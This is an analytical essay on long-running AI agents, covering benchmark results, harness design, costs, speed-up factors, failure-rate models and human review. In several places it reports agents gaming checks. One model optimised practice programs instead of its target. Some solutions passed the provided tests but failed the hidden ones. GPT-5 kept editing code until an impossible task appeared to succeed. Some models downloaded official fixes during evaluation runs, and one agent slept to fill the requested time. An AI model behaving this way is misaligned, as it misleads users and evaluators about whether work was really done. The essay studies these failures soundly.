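A harness can also tell an agent to check its work before stopping. This helps only if the checks resemble the conditions in which people will use the result. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often checks do, using 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft and making a database faster, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Agents could test their solutions on some of the cases, but their scores depended on hidden ones.

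Fourteen models each attempted every task eight times in the same harness. On the 21 tasks where Cole and colleagues could compare scores on the provided and hidden cases, solutions scored 18 points lower on the hidden ones. The agents expected a drop of only 5.5 points, and overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points on average. On the software tasks, about one attempt in seven passed every check on the provided cases but scored zero on the hidden ones. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol was supposed to speed up a small version of the Python language but sped up the practice programs instead.

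Cole and colleagues call the 18 points a "deployment gap", although the hidden cases are also part of the test and the solutions never reached customers. Excluding two tasks whose provided data deliberately came from different conditions reduces the gap to 12 points. The researchers rejected tasks that leading models did well on, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary work.

In an experiment on two tasks, telling agents to check their changes did not raise their scores on the hidden tests. All the agents had another hour with their finished work, and some were told to check every change on the provided cases and keep the original if nothing did better. These agents resubmitted their work unchanged 18% of the time, compared with 3% for the others.

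The provided cases were more useful for choosing between attempts. Picking the one of eight attempts that scored best on them raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random pick, about half the gain from a perfect choice. A harness that makes several attempts and keeps the one that scores best on such cases could therefore improve the result, but its report that everything passed would still warrant caution.

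### Errors in both directions

A model can easily perform worse in an evaluation than it would in a good product. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. In METR's comparison, the scoring program rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and the researcher had to rescore them. A company may also train a model for its own harness. The researcher thought GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding, might do much better in Codex than GPT-5 did, but doubted it would more than double the horizon.

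A test can also make an agent look more autonomous than the product built on it. People using a product are often around to answer questions, and its makers may want the agent to stop when a request is unclear. A forum user, tdko, describes asking coding agents for something that turned out to be impossible as written. GPT-5 kept changing the code until it appeared to succeed, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually stopped and asked. tdko preferred being asked but expected that behaviour to score worse on METR's test, where nobody replies. In a product, the same question ends the turn, so a usage log records a short run even if the agent could have guessed correctly and carried on. Such questions can explain only some short turns, since Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code rarely asks for clarification.

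### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To isolate the effect of the harness, a comparison has to keep the model version, reasoning effort, tasks, instructions and budgets the same. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of AI research skills, equalised web access, budgets and prompts. But it ran GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, so Codex's better results could come from the model, the harness or both.

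Web access can affect results more than the harness does. When Liu and Han allowed it in early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub, which hosts the code, in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. Comparisons of harnesses should also show agents the same time limit and run each harness more than once. Cole and colleagues found that the time limit can change when a model stops, even if the model never reaches it. Vats and Golev recommend publishing token use, delays and the full harness specification alongside the pass rate.

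Human replies are harder to equalise. Evaluators could tell the agent in both harnesses that nobody will answer its questions, which tests how far it gets alone. They could instead give the same prepared answers in both whenever it asks, which is closer to how people use the product. If an agent fails without answers but succeeds with them, its short turns in use may come from needing information that only the user has.

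## Cost, speed and memory limits on long runs

A language model keeps no memory between passes through the loop, so before each action the harness resends the whole history, including the instructions, the files the model has opened, the output of every command and everything the model has written. The history grows with every step, which makes later steps cost more, and eventually it no longer fits in the context window. Even an agent with a good harness and full permission would run into both problems.

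### The price of rereading

Suppose a run starts with s tokens of instructions and each step adds another a tokens. Over n steps, the model reads

n × s + a × n × (n − 1) / 2

tokens in total. The second part grows with the square of n, so in a long run, twice as many steps means almost four times as much reading.

Caching makes most of that reading cheap, because the provider stores the results of processing the earlier text and reuses them for the next request. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Storing text in the cache for five minutes costs $5 per million tokens, and each later read costs $0.20 per million, a twentieth of the normal input price.

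The table applies these prices to an invented run. It starts with 20,000 tokens, and each step adds 2,000, of which the model writes 500 and its tools return 1,500. The cache never expires. In the last row, the harness also replaces the history with a 5,000-token summary after every 100 steps.

| Method | 100 steps | 400 steps | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | $48.60 | $674.40 | 13.9 times |
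| Caching | $4.43 | $41.45 | 9.4 times |
| Caching and summaries | $4.43 | $18.54 | 4.2 times |

In the 400-step run without summaries, the model writes 200,000 tokens and reads 168 million. Caching cuts the bill by 94%, but four times as many steps still cost over nine times as much, because the model rereads as much as it would without caching. Summaries limit the history to about 225,000 tokens, so the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

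Pauses can undo some of the saving. A five-minute cache expires while a test suite runs for six minutes or a developer takes ten minutes to answer a question. Halfway through the 400-step run, storing the history again would cost about $2.10, compared with 8 cents to read it from the cache. Twenty pauses like this, spread evenly through the run, would double the bill. A one-hour cache avoids most of this extra cost and adds about $2.50 over the whole run.

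Caching produced a similar saving on actual runs. In OWE-Bench, the set of 26 engineering tasks described above, Cole and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 used an average of 210.7 million tokens per attempt and cost $105. Without caching, the same tokens would have cost nearly $1,700 at the price of $8 per million input tokens listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. GPT-6 Astra used fewer than half as many tokens but cost more than twice as much, so token counts are a poor guide to a run's cost.

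### Waiting for the model and its commands

Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens per second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. At that speed, the model in the 400-step example would need 63 minutes to write its 200,000 tokens, and running its commands would add to that time.

Anthropic's fast mode runs Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times as fast for double the token price, but it can't speed up the programs that the agent starts. Cole and colleagues found that at longer time limits, the Claude models they studied spent about half their time waiting for commands to finish. Fast mode would cut the total time of such a run by at most 30%. The GPT models in the study more often ran commands in the background and kept working.

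### When the history no longer fits

Anthropic's recent models have a context window of a million tokens, which the example run would fill after 490 steps. The run can continue if the harness summarises the history, or if the agent keeps notes in files and reads them at the start of a new session.

A summary may keep the plan but drop a user's early instruction not to touch a certain database table. The agent then has no sign that anything is missing and may change the table. It may also repeat an approach that has already failed, or rely on a number without knowing which file it came from. Files preserve exact wording, but only of what the agent wrote down, and an outdated note can mislead a new session.

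Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, treat memory as one of several limits a long job can reach before it is done. A job lasting days exceeds the size of the context window, the lifetime of the process running the agent, the typical time between failures and the time between a person's checks on it. A budget also limits the job. They built an agent to handle each of these limits.

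| What runs out | How the agent continues |
|---|---|
| Context window | It keeps everything it needs in short files, each summarising more detailed ones |
| Process lifetime | A clock starts a fresh session, which reads those files |
| Time between failures | A monitoring program restarts the agent from its last saved state, but halts it after repeated restarts |
| Time until a person attends | The agent applies the person's earlier answers, which it has saved |
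| Budget | Cheaper models do the work first, and a stronger one takes over only after they fail review twice |

The main agent starts, reads its state file, acts, updates the file and stops. The harness does not end the session until the agent has saved its state. The main agent's context stays small because the agent may read at most 40 lines of any log and must delegate the rest to other agents.

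This agent spent ten days reproducing a published result about training AI models, with a person checking in once a day. Its context was reset 47 times, about once every five hours, and it resumed from its files each time. Written rules did not always prevent mistakes. One of the agents working under it stopped watching a training job too early, which left expensive computers idle. A rule against this was added to the instructions of every such agent, but it happened again. The problem stopped only after the harness was changed to prevent agents from ending a turn while a job was still running.

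Nijkamp and colleagues call the campaign an existence proof. With one campaign and no comparison run, they can't say how often the design would work or which parts of it mattered. But the campaign shows that a job can continue long after the context window has filled, if the harness saves the right information.

### More time and better work

Agents can also use extra time well. Cole and colleagues ran six models on OWE-Bench with time limits ranging from 1/128 of the full allowance to all of it. For a typical task, the full limit was eight hours and the shortest was under four minutes.

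Every model scored higher with more time, but the ranking changed. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time. The two were level at a quarter, and at the full limit Fable 5.2 led by 10 points. Each doubling of the time added about 5 points for the GPT models, at short and long limits alike. For the Claude models, the gain rose from about 2 points at the shortest limits to about 10 at the longest. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained only about 11 points over the whole range. Someone who relies on a test with a one-hour limit could therefore choose the wrong model for an overnight run.

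The GPT models used almost all of the time they had. Fable 5.2 stopped after 82% to 88% of it, and Opus 5.5 after 60% to 75%. In a separate experiment, Cole and colleagues told Opus 5.5 that it had either four hours or eight. With the longer limit it scored 14.3 points higher on aircraft design and 7.1 points higher on storm-surge forecasting, although no run reached its limit and about four-fifths of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. Opus 5.5 apparently plans its work to fit the time it is told it has, so a user might get more thorough work by mentioning a longer deadline. But GLM-5.3 worked equally long and scored the same on the aircraft task whether its limit was eight hours or sixteen.

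Cole and colleagues also compared one full-length run with two half-length runs, keeping whichever half-length run did better on the provided cases. On five tasks, the full-length run scored 5.7 points higher. The gains from more time eventually shrink. On two tasks where they tracked progress, the score rose by about 9 points in the second quarter of a run and 2 points in the last. Another hour in a new run added half a point.

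### When more hours are a poor purchase

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether longer tasks were becoming too expensive for agents. Ord divided the cost of completing a task at a model's 50% time horizon by the length of that horizon, which gives a price per hour of human work, however long the agent takes. Ord read the costs from a METR chart showing how each model's horizon grew with its budget. On that chart, a software engineer cost about $120 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour ones, and OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Ord concluded that real use would fall further behind METR's trend over time, because the longest tasks would be too expensive when models first became able to do them.

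The dollar figures now look too high. Ord already suspected that the costs for OpenAI's models were too high, because METR seemed to have estimated them from the prices of the older o1. His calculation also probably overstates the cost of a typical task, because it divides the spending cap per task in METR's chart by the model's horizon. The cap has to cover tasks much longer than the horizon, since some of the successes that raise the horizon come from those tasks. A model may finish a task near its horizon for a small part of the cap.

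Prices have also fallen. Claude Opus 4.1, which Ord used as an example, costs $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, nearly four times as much as the newer Opus 5.5. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to a related argument by Ord, argues that the cost of any fixed level of capability falls fast. If so, high prices would only briefly delay the use of agents for each new length of task.

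Ord's observation that each extra dollar spent on an agent achieves less has held up better. In July, METR (2026) proposed measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which hiring a person starts to give better results than running the agent. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Judging from interviews with two prolific contributors, each 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour.

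METR spent more than $10,000 on six agent runs from the same starting program and estimated the agents' expenditure horizons at between zero and $3,000. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real improvement to the program. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did improve it, but beyond a few thousand dollars, the money would have been better spent on a person. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so cheaper tokens would have saved little. METR thinks its harness was inefficient but doubts that a better one would change the horizons dramatically, though newer models might.

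*Agent economics*, a back-of-the-envelope model, is more pessimistic about long tasks. It assumes that the success rate of an agent with a two-hour horizon halves with every two hours added to the task, so only one attempt in 32 would succeed on a ten-hour task. If each attempt cost 1/32 as much as a person doing the same work, the agent would cost as much as the person for each success. Halving the agent's price would only move the break-even point to 12 hours.

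This result depends heavily on the assumed curve. Under METR's formula, with the earlier example's β of 0.8, the agent would need fewer than five attempts on average and cost about a seventh as much as the person. Both calculations leave out the cost of checking each attempt, which could easily exceed the token bill. They also assume that attempts are independent, but an agent that fails a task once often keeps failing it.

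### What customers and AI companies can afford

AI companies' own researchers use agents on a scale that few customers could afford. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of agent work a day at API prices, the prices outside developers pay. The 90th percentile was above $7,000. Eight hours of skilled human work costs $1,200 at the $150 an hour that METR assumed, so the median was about half the cost of a human workday and the 90th percentile was nearly six times that cost.

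Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that top researchers were using up to $23,000 a day by 18 November, when OpenAI published an update. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measures that growth by the value of researchers' usage at API prices.

The Rundown AI, a newsletter, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed what this usage actually costs it. The figures also give little indication of how long each run lasts, because $7,000 of usage in a day could come from one large job or a hundred small ones. Many researchers run several agents at once, and by mid-August the research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

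Anyone's run can stop outright because of a crash, a spending cap or a full context window in a harness that can't summarise. Providers' usage limits mostly affect customers, and they left one of the paper-writing agents described earlier idle for 6.3 hours. Anthropic sets higher request limits for customers in higher tiers and negotiates custom limits with the largest. An AI company can decide how much capacity its own researchers get, but its supply of chips is limited. OpenAI expects that computing power may hold back its research more as other bottlenecks ease.

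Price usually limits long runs differently, by making them a bad deal before anyone starts them. A customer pays the list price and must weigh the likely result against the cost of hiring a person. An AI company can run its own models without paying another company's profit margin, and a small improvement to its next model may be worth far more to it than a finished bug fix is to most customers. It can therefore justify long runs that would not be worth the money for others.

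None of these limits explains why the median turn in Claude Code lasted 45 seconds. The 100-step run in the example costs less than $5 and uses under a quarter of the context window. Usage limits may lead some people to use their agents less, but they cap total use over a period, so a user can reach them through many short turns as easily as through one long one.

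## Converting human hours into agent run time

Part of the distance between the five-hour horizon and the 42-minute turn comes from comparing human task time with run time. The speed-up factor converts one into the other. It is human task time divided by the agent's run time on the same task, so

run time = human task time / speed-up factor

METR says agents are faster largely because they take fewer actions and often write code in one go. It describes them as "several times faster" without giving an exact factor, so the table shows what three plausible values would imply.

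| Speed-up factor | Run time for a five-hour task | Human work in a 42-minute turn |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 minutes | 2 hours 6 minutes |
| 7 | 43 minutes | 4 hours 54 minutes |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 7 hours |

If agents work about 7 times as fast as humans, a 42-minute turn could hold about five hours of human work, and the difference between the two figures would come entirely from measuring one in agent run time and the other in human time. If agents work 3 times as fast, the turn could hold only about two of those five hours.

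### Why a factor of seven would not close the gap

Seven is just the number that makes the two figures agree. Even if it were right, the figures would still measure different things, because one is a threshold for success and the other is a percentile of turn lengths, whether or not the agent succeeded.

A percentile of all turns also depends on who else uses the product. Suppose a log holds 100,000 turns, 100 of them longer than 42 minutes. If new users add 100,000 short turns, the long ones go from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000 and the 99.9th percentile falls, although nobody has changed how they handle long jobs.

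An average factor could overstate the work in the longest turns. A turn can be long because the job was big or because the agent was slow. A 40-minute turn, for example, could be a two-hour job at a factor of 3 or a job of 6 hours 40 minutes at a factor of 10. The longest turns therefore include a disproportionate number of slow ones.

Some of that slowness comes from waiting. Suppose a five-hour task consists of four hours of thinking and typing and one hour of training a model. An agent that thinks and types ten times as fast as a person still has to wait an hour for the training, so it takes 84 minutes and the factor is 3.6. The factor on this task could never exceed 5, however fast the agent became.

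Failed runs have no conversion factor because the agent has not completed the task, but they still take time. In one evaluation in *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on analyzing biological images, the worst-scoring runs took a median of 21 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for the good ones.

A successful run may also leave work for a person. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), code changes that passed the tests still needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average, on jobs that had taken the original maintainers 1.3 hours. Even an agent that finished instantly would have made those jobs only three times as fast. METR calls the repair times very rough, and the agents are now more than a year old, but run time leaves out the time a person spends on repairs, whichever agent is used.

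### Factors from a twentieth to a thousand

Studies that time people and agents on the same work get very different results. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared them on tasks from a range of occupations. On the tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time, which makes them about 8.5 times as fast. This is the closest result to METR's "several times faster".

The factor is far higher in a study of building engineering. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Buildrix*, gave agents eight projects that engineers had already completed, such as forecasting a building's energy use. The engineers reported spending 8 to 160 hours per project. The agents averaged 9 minutes per run and scored 78 out of 100, compared with 84 for the engineers. Dividing the engineers' hours by the agents' average run time gives factors of roughly 50 to 1,000.

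I would not apply those factors to other work. Eight projects is a small sample, and the engineers reported their own hours. The contributors had also answered questions generated by a language model about what each project required. The agents succeeded 5% of the time with the contributors' original, vaguer requests, compared with 76% after the clarification. The 9 minutes don't include the time spent writing the better request.

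Agents are often slower than people at work that involves clicking around a screen. *ComponentBench* (2026) tests agents on individual parts of a user interface. The fastest agent set-up took 3.7 times as long as a person, and the slowest took 21.5 times as long. On the everyday online tasks in *ClawBench* (2026), the median time was 266 seconds for people, 593 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 621 for Qwen 3.5.

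| Study | Work | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| *ComponentBench* | Using single parts of an interface | 0.05 to 0.27 |
| *ClawBench* | Everyday online tasks, all runs | 0.43 to 0.45 |
| *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* | Tasks from many occupations, where both succeeded | 8.5 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Building-engineering projects | Roughly 50 to 1,000 |

A computer-use agent typically looks at a screenshot, decides what to do, acts and waits for the next screenshot. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual delay between an action and the next screenshot at two to three seconds, not counting the model's thinking time. In the games of *Realtime-Bench* (2026), people acted every 0.87 seconds on average and agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. People lose this advantage when the hard part is understanding the task. On the same benchmark's web tasks, which have detailed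 and unfamiliar rules, the best agent succeeded 52.2% of the time and people 7.3%.

Even on identical tasks, the conversion factor depends on the model and its settings. Aggarwal and colleagues found that Kimi K3 matched GPT-6 Astra's score on a set of desktop tasks but took 4.4 times as long. Raising the reasoning effort of Gemini 3 Flash Preview from low to medium cut its average time from 492 seconds to 268. At medium effort, the model wrote more text per task but needed far fewer steps, because at low effort it kept repeating actions that didn't work.

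The factor may also rise with the length of the task, so that it is higher for a five-hour job than for a ten-minute one. This would raise the estimate of how much work fits into a 42-minute turn, while the surplus of slow runs among long turns would lower it. I don't know which effect is larger, but combining two existing sets of measurements could show this. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, estimates how long each task takes a human, and Aggarwal and colleagues timed agents on 52 of them.

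### Whether agents can judge their own run time

If agents could forecast their run time, users could ask before walking away how long a job would take. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether they can, using 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to rebuilding whole programs. The agents were Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, all at maximum reasoning effort.

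Each agent first forecast how long a task would take, then did the task in a separate session with no time limit. All three agents had a median forecast of 15 minutes. Their median run times were 13 minutes for Fable 5.1, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Individual forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and most were too high. Half the runs ended within 15 minutes even with no time limit and nobody to interrupt, which suggests that many short turns in ordinary use may end because the agent has finished the job.

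In an earlier trial, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked models to estimate how long a task would take a skilled professional and how long it would take the models themselves. Fable 5's estimates for the professional were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. The ratio was close to 1 on short tasks and rose to roughly 10 on long ones. For one very large job, rebuilding the program LuaJIT, Fable 5 estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a person. These estimates are weak evidence about the true ratio because the models forecast their own times poorly.

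The main experiment tested whether agents could work for as long as a user asked. Each agent attempted every task at three requested durations, with the longest typically 16 times the shortest.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the request | Typical error | Increase in run time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2 times | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8 times | 5.0 times |
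| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9 times | 1.9 times |

Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed, so it ran over when asked for a short run and stopped early when asked for a long one. It kept closer to the requested time on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. Swapping the harnesses on a smaller set of tasks changed the pattern much less than swapping the models did.

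Agents that ran for the requested time did not always use all of it. Of 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent explicitly slept after appearing to finish in 14 and rechecked earlier work in 74. Each agent scored the same with the longest requested time as with the shortest on nearly two-thirds of tasks, and higher on only about a quarter. A usage log would show the same turn length whether Astra worked for an hour or worked for ten minutes and slept for 50.

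Agents were better at estimating how long a finished run had taken, as long as their history contained timestamps. Removing these and other clues increased Sol's typical error from a factor of 1.07 to a factor of 5.38. An agent's report of its own working time is therefore a poor substitute for an external clock.

### Shorter runs that contain more work

Run time can fall while agents take on more work. Anthropic noted in its study of Claude Code that more capable models may finish the same job sooner and that subagents let more work happen at once, both of which shorten turns. If the speed-up factor doubled from 7 to 14, agents could do a job of nearly ten human hours in the same 42 minutes, and the logged turn length would not change.

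Faster output shortens the time an agent spends writing, but not the time it spends waiting for commands to finish. Parallel subagents can shorten a run more, but the main agent has to wait for the slowest one, as *SquidAgent* (2026) explains. Suppose one agent would need 42 minutes for a task that takes a person five hours. If it splits the task among three subagents that take 12, 12 and 18 minutes, and spends another 5 minutes dividing the work and combining the results, the run takes 23 minutes. The ratio of human time to run time rises from 7 to 13 for the same task, although the agents do 5 minutes more work in total.

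The gain is often smaller in practice, because agents repeat each other's work or wait for each other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten long command-line tasks. Telling GPT-6 Astra to use Codex's built-in subagents made it 1.34 times faster at 2.9 times the cost, with no change in accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 was slower with Claude Code's subagents and cost 1.5 times as much. On one task, its main agent spent 73% of the time waiting for the subagents.

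Mao and colleagues then replaced the main agent with a shared list of tasks and findings. Two copies of Opus 5.5 working this way finished in an average of 65 minutes, compared with 131 for one agent in Claude Code. Accuracy rose from 82% to 93%, and the total cost fell slightly. They tested their own system on only ten tasks, but the result shows that better coordination can halve run time without reducing the work done.

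METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that people can also run several agents at once on separate jobs, which complicates any measure of time per task. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) avoids the problem by counting the person's time instead of the agent's. It covers 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work, and METR divided that estimate by the time each person spent actively using Claude Code.

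The resulting time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the person with the lowest ran barely more than one. METR can't say whether running more agents caused the difference, and it treats these factors as upper limits on the real productivity gain.

They also leave out the agent's run time, so they are not speed-up factors in the sense used here. In one session, a person typed two messages and received an estimated 785 minutes of work, a 196-fold time saving. That figure counts only the person's time, so it would be the same if the agent had run all afternoon.

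### What to record besides clock time

To compare usage with a time horizon, a log should include an estimate of how long each job would take a human, whether the result was usable, and how long a person spent repairing it. A job that spans several turns should have a single entry, because otherwise a five-hour task that the user checked four times looks like five small ones.

To explain changes in run time, a log also needs to separate its parts. Aggarwal and colleagues record the agent's own time separately from the time its software environment takes. For parallel work, *SwarmBench* (2026) defines a "parallelism gain":

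parallelism gain = (total model time + total tool time) / clock time

A run that completes 60 minutes of model and tool time in 24 minutes has a gain of 2.5. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) instead counts the steps along the longest chain of work, and this count doesn't depend on how fast a provider serves the model. It warns that redundant subagents can make a run look impressively parallel, so these measures need to be reported with answer quality and total tokens used.

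Clock time still matters for supervision because it shows how long an agent worked without human input. But an agent that works twice as fast can take twice as many actions in the same 42 minutes, so logs should also record the number of actions between human inputs.

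## How human check-ins lengthen the work an agent can finish

An agent that someone checks every hour can finish jobs it would usually fail if left alone all day. How much longer those jobs can be depends on how the risk of failure builds up over a task and on how many of the agent's mistakes the person notices.

### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why agents do worse on longer tasks. He assumed that an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of human task time, however far it has already got. Statisticians call the risk of failing at a given moment, among cases that have survived so far, the hazard rate, so this is a constant-hazard model. It gives

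success = 2^(−task length / 50% horizon)

The 50% horizon is therefore the agent's half-life. An agent with a four-hour horizon completes 50% of four-hour tasks, 25% of eight-hour tasks and 6% of 16-hour tasks. Ord reasons that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole. If an eight-hour task is made up of two four-hour tasks, the agent has a 50% chance of completing each and so a 25% chance of completing both.

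Taking logarithms gives the longest task that someone can delegate if they need a success rate of p:

horizon at rate p = 50% horizon × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

At 80% reliability, the task length an agent can handle is 0.223/0.693, or about 0.32, of its 50% horizon. At 99%, the fraction is 0.0145, or about 1/69. An agent with a four-hour horizon could take on 77-minute tasks at 80% reliability but only three-and-a-half-minute tasks at 99%. Each additional nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the task length by about ten.

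### Shorter 80% horizons than the model predicts

When Ord wrote, METR's best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio between them, 0.25, was close enough to Ord's 0.32 that noise could explain the difference. Later models fit less well. Wikipedia's *METR* lists both horizons for each model, and the last column below applies Ord's ratio to the 50% figures from Time Horizon 1.1.

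| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, METR | 80% horizon, constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 121 minutes | 24 minutes | 39 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 32 minutes | 69 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 42 minutes | 103 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 minutes | 70 minutes | 231 minutes |

Some of this gap comes from METR's curve rather than the agents. When METR ran a check that counted Opus 4.6's failures on very short tasks as successes, the gap was much smaller. Its curve gave an 80% horizon of a little over 2 hours, where Ord's ratio would predict 2 hours 54 minutes. Errors in the human times also contribute to the gap. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that, without those errors, Opus 4.6 would have a 50% horizon of about 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 16 minutes. That raises the ratio of the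 80% horizon to the 50% horizon from a tenth to a sixth, still only half of what constant hazard predicts.

In a blog post, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rise or fall as a task goes on. It adds one number, k, to Ord's formula:

success = 2^(−(task length / 50% horizon)^k)

A k of 1 gives a constant hazard, and a k below 1 gives a falling one. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and a k of about 0.37 for people. This convinced Ord to drop the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Agents seemed to fail more often at the start of a task than later on.

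That conclusion may not follow. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the rest have a half-life of 16 hours. Average success is then 45% on four-hour tasks and 36% on eight-hour ones. A single half-life that gave 45% at four hours would give only 20% at eight. The average falls more slowly, even though the hazard never falls within any task, because almost all the eight-hour successes come from tasks with the longer half-life.

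Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's usual curve cannot distinguish these explanations with any amount of data. Repeated runs can help. If tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, two runs of the same task will usually both succeed or both fail, whereas random accidents would make the results differ more often. Zhao used how often both runs succeed to estimate how the hazard changes within a task, and found no sign that it falls. For all five leading models in METR's first data release, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard.

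The evidence for a rise is weaker. It depends on assumptions that can't be tested with METR's data, such as that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. In the newer release, the evidence disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that METR timed people on. Even if the rise is real, it could mean either that errors compound or that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time people need. To find out which, Zhao suggests running agents on the same task cut off at several lengths.

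### Counting steps instead of hours

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) varied the length of the same kind of task. Nine models worked through artificial exercises of up to 32 steps, such as keeping track of account balances, and a program checked their answers. A constant chance of failure at each step fitted the results best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

In one exercise, agents had to use a tool to follow a hidden chain in which each link revealed only the next. Success fell much faster here than it would under a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failure at every step. Qwen2.5-72B finished 8-step chains 87% of the time but 16-step chains only 13% of the time, compared with a predicted 76%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 27%, compared with a predicted 45%.

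Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. This is weaker evidence that failure accelerates, because the agents rarely recovered from a mistake. One early error could make many later steps wrong even if the risk of a first error stayed the same.

The models are old or small by late-2026 standards, and the paper's projections for real benchmarks don't follow from its numbers. It gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success over eight steps, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%. The more useful result is that performance on a short chain was a poor predictor of performance on a chain twice as long.

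These disagreements matter most when deciding whether to delegate work that has to be very reliable. The table shows the longest task an agent with a four-hour horizon could take on under each curve, using k = 0.6 for the Weibull curve and β = 0.8, as in the earlier example, for METR's.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull curve | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77 minutes | 36 minutes | 42 minutes |
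| 90% | 36 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 99% | 3.5 minutes | 12 seconds | 46 seconds |

Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted half the AI models better and METR's curve fitted the other half better, so the data don't favour either. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". But under any of the three curves, almost no useful job is short enough to hand over with a 99% chance of success unless someone or something checks the result.

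### An eight-hour job in eight pieces

Suppose the agent with a four-hour horizon gets a job that would take a person eight hours. With a constant hazard, it succeeds 25% of the time if left alone.

The job could instead be divided into eight one-hour pieces, with a reviewer checking each before the next begins. The agent gets each piece right 2^(−1/4), or 84%, of the time. Dividing the job doesn't help by itself, because the chance of getting all eight pieces right on the first try is still 0.84 to the eighth power, or 25%. But if a perfect reviewer returns every failed piece for another try, the job always ends up right. Each piece takes an average of 1/0.84, or 1.19, attempts, so the agent does about nine and a half hours' worth of work instead of eight.

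A reviewer who catches only 80% of failures still helps a great deal. Out of 100 attempts at a piece, about 84 are right and 16 are wrong. The reviewer returns 13 of the wrong ones and accepts 3. About 96.4% of the accepted pieces are right, so the chance that all eight pieces of the job are right is 0.964 to the eighth power, or 74%. An agent working alone would need a horizon of almost 19 hours to do as well on this job. The job succeeds 49% of the time with a reviewer who catches half the failures, and 93% of the time with one who catches 95%.

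The main drawback of check-ins is the time they take the reviewer. Suppose each review takes five minutes to get started plus a tenth of the time a person would need to do the piece. The table compares ways of dividing the same job, assuming the reviewer catches 80% of failures.

| Pieces | Agent's success on each | Average number of reviews | Reviewer's time | Whole job right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
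| One of 8 hours | 25% | 2.5 | 133 minutes | 63% |
| Two of 4 hours | 50% | 3.3 | 97 minutes | 69% |
| Four of 2 hours | 71% | 5.2 | 89 minutes | 73% |
| Eight of 1 hour | 84% | 9.2 | 101 minutes | 74% |
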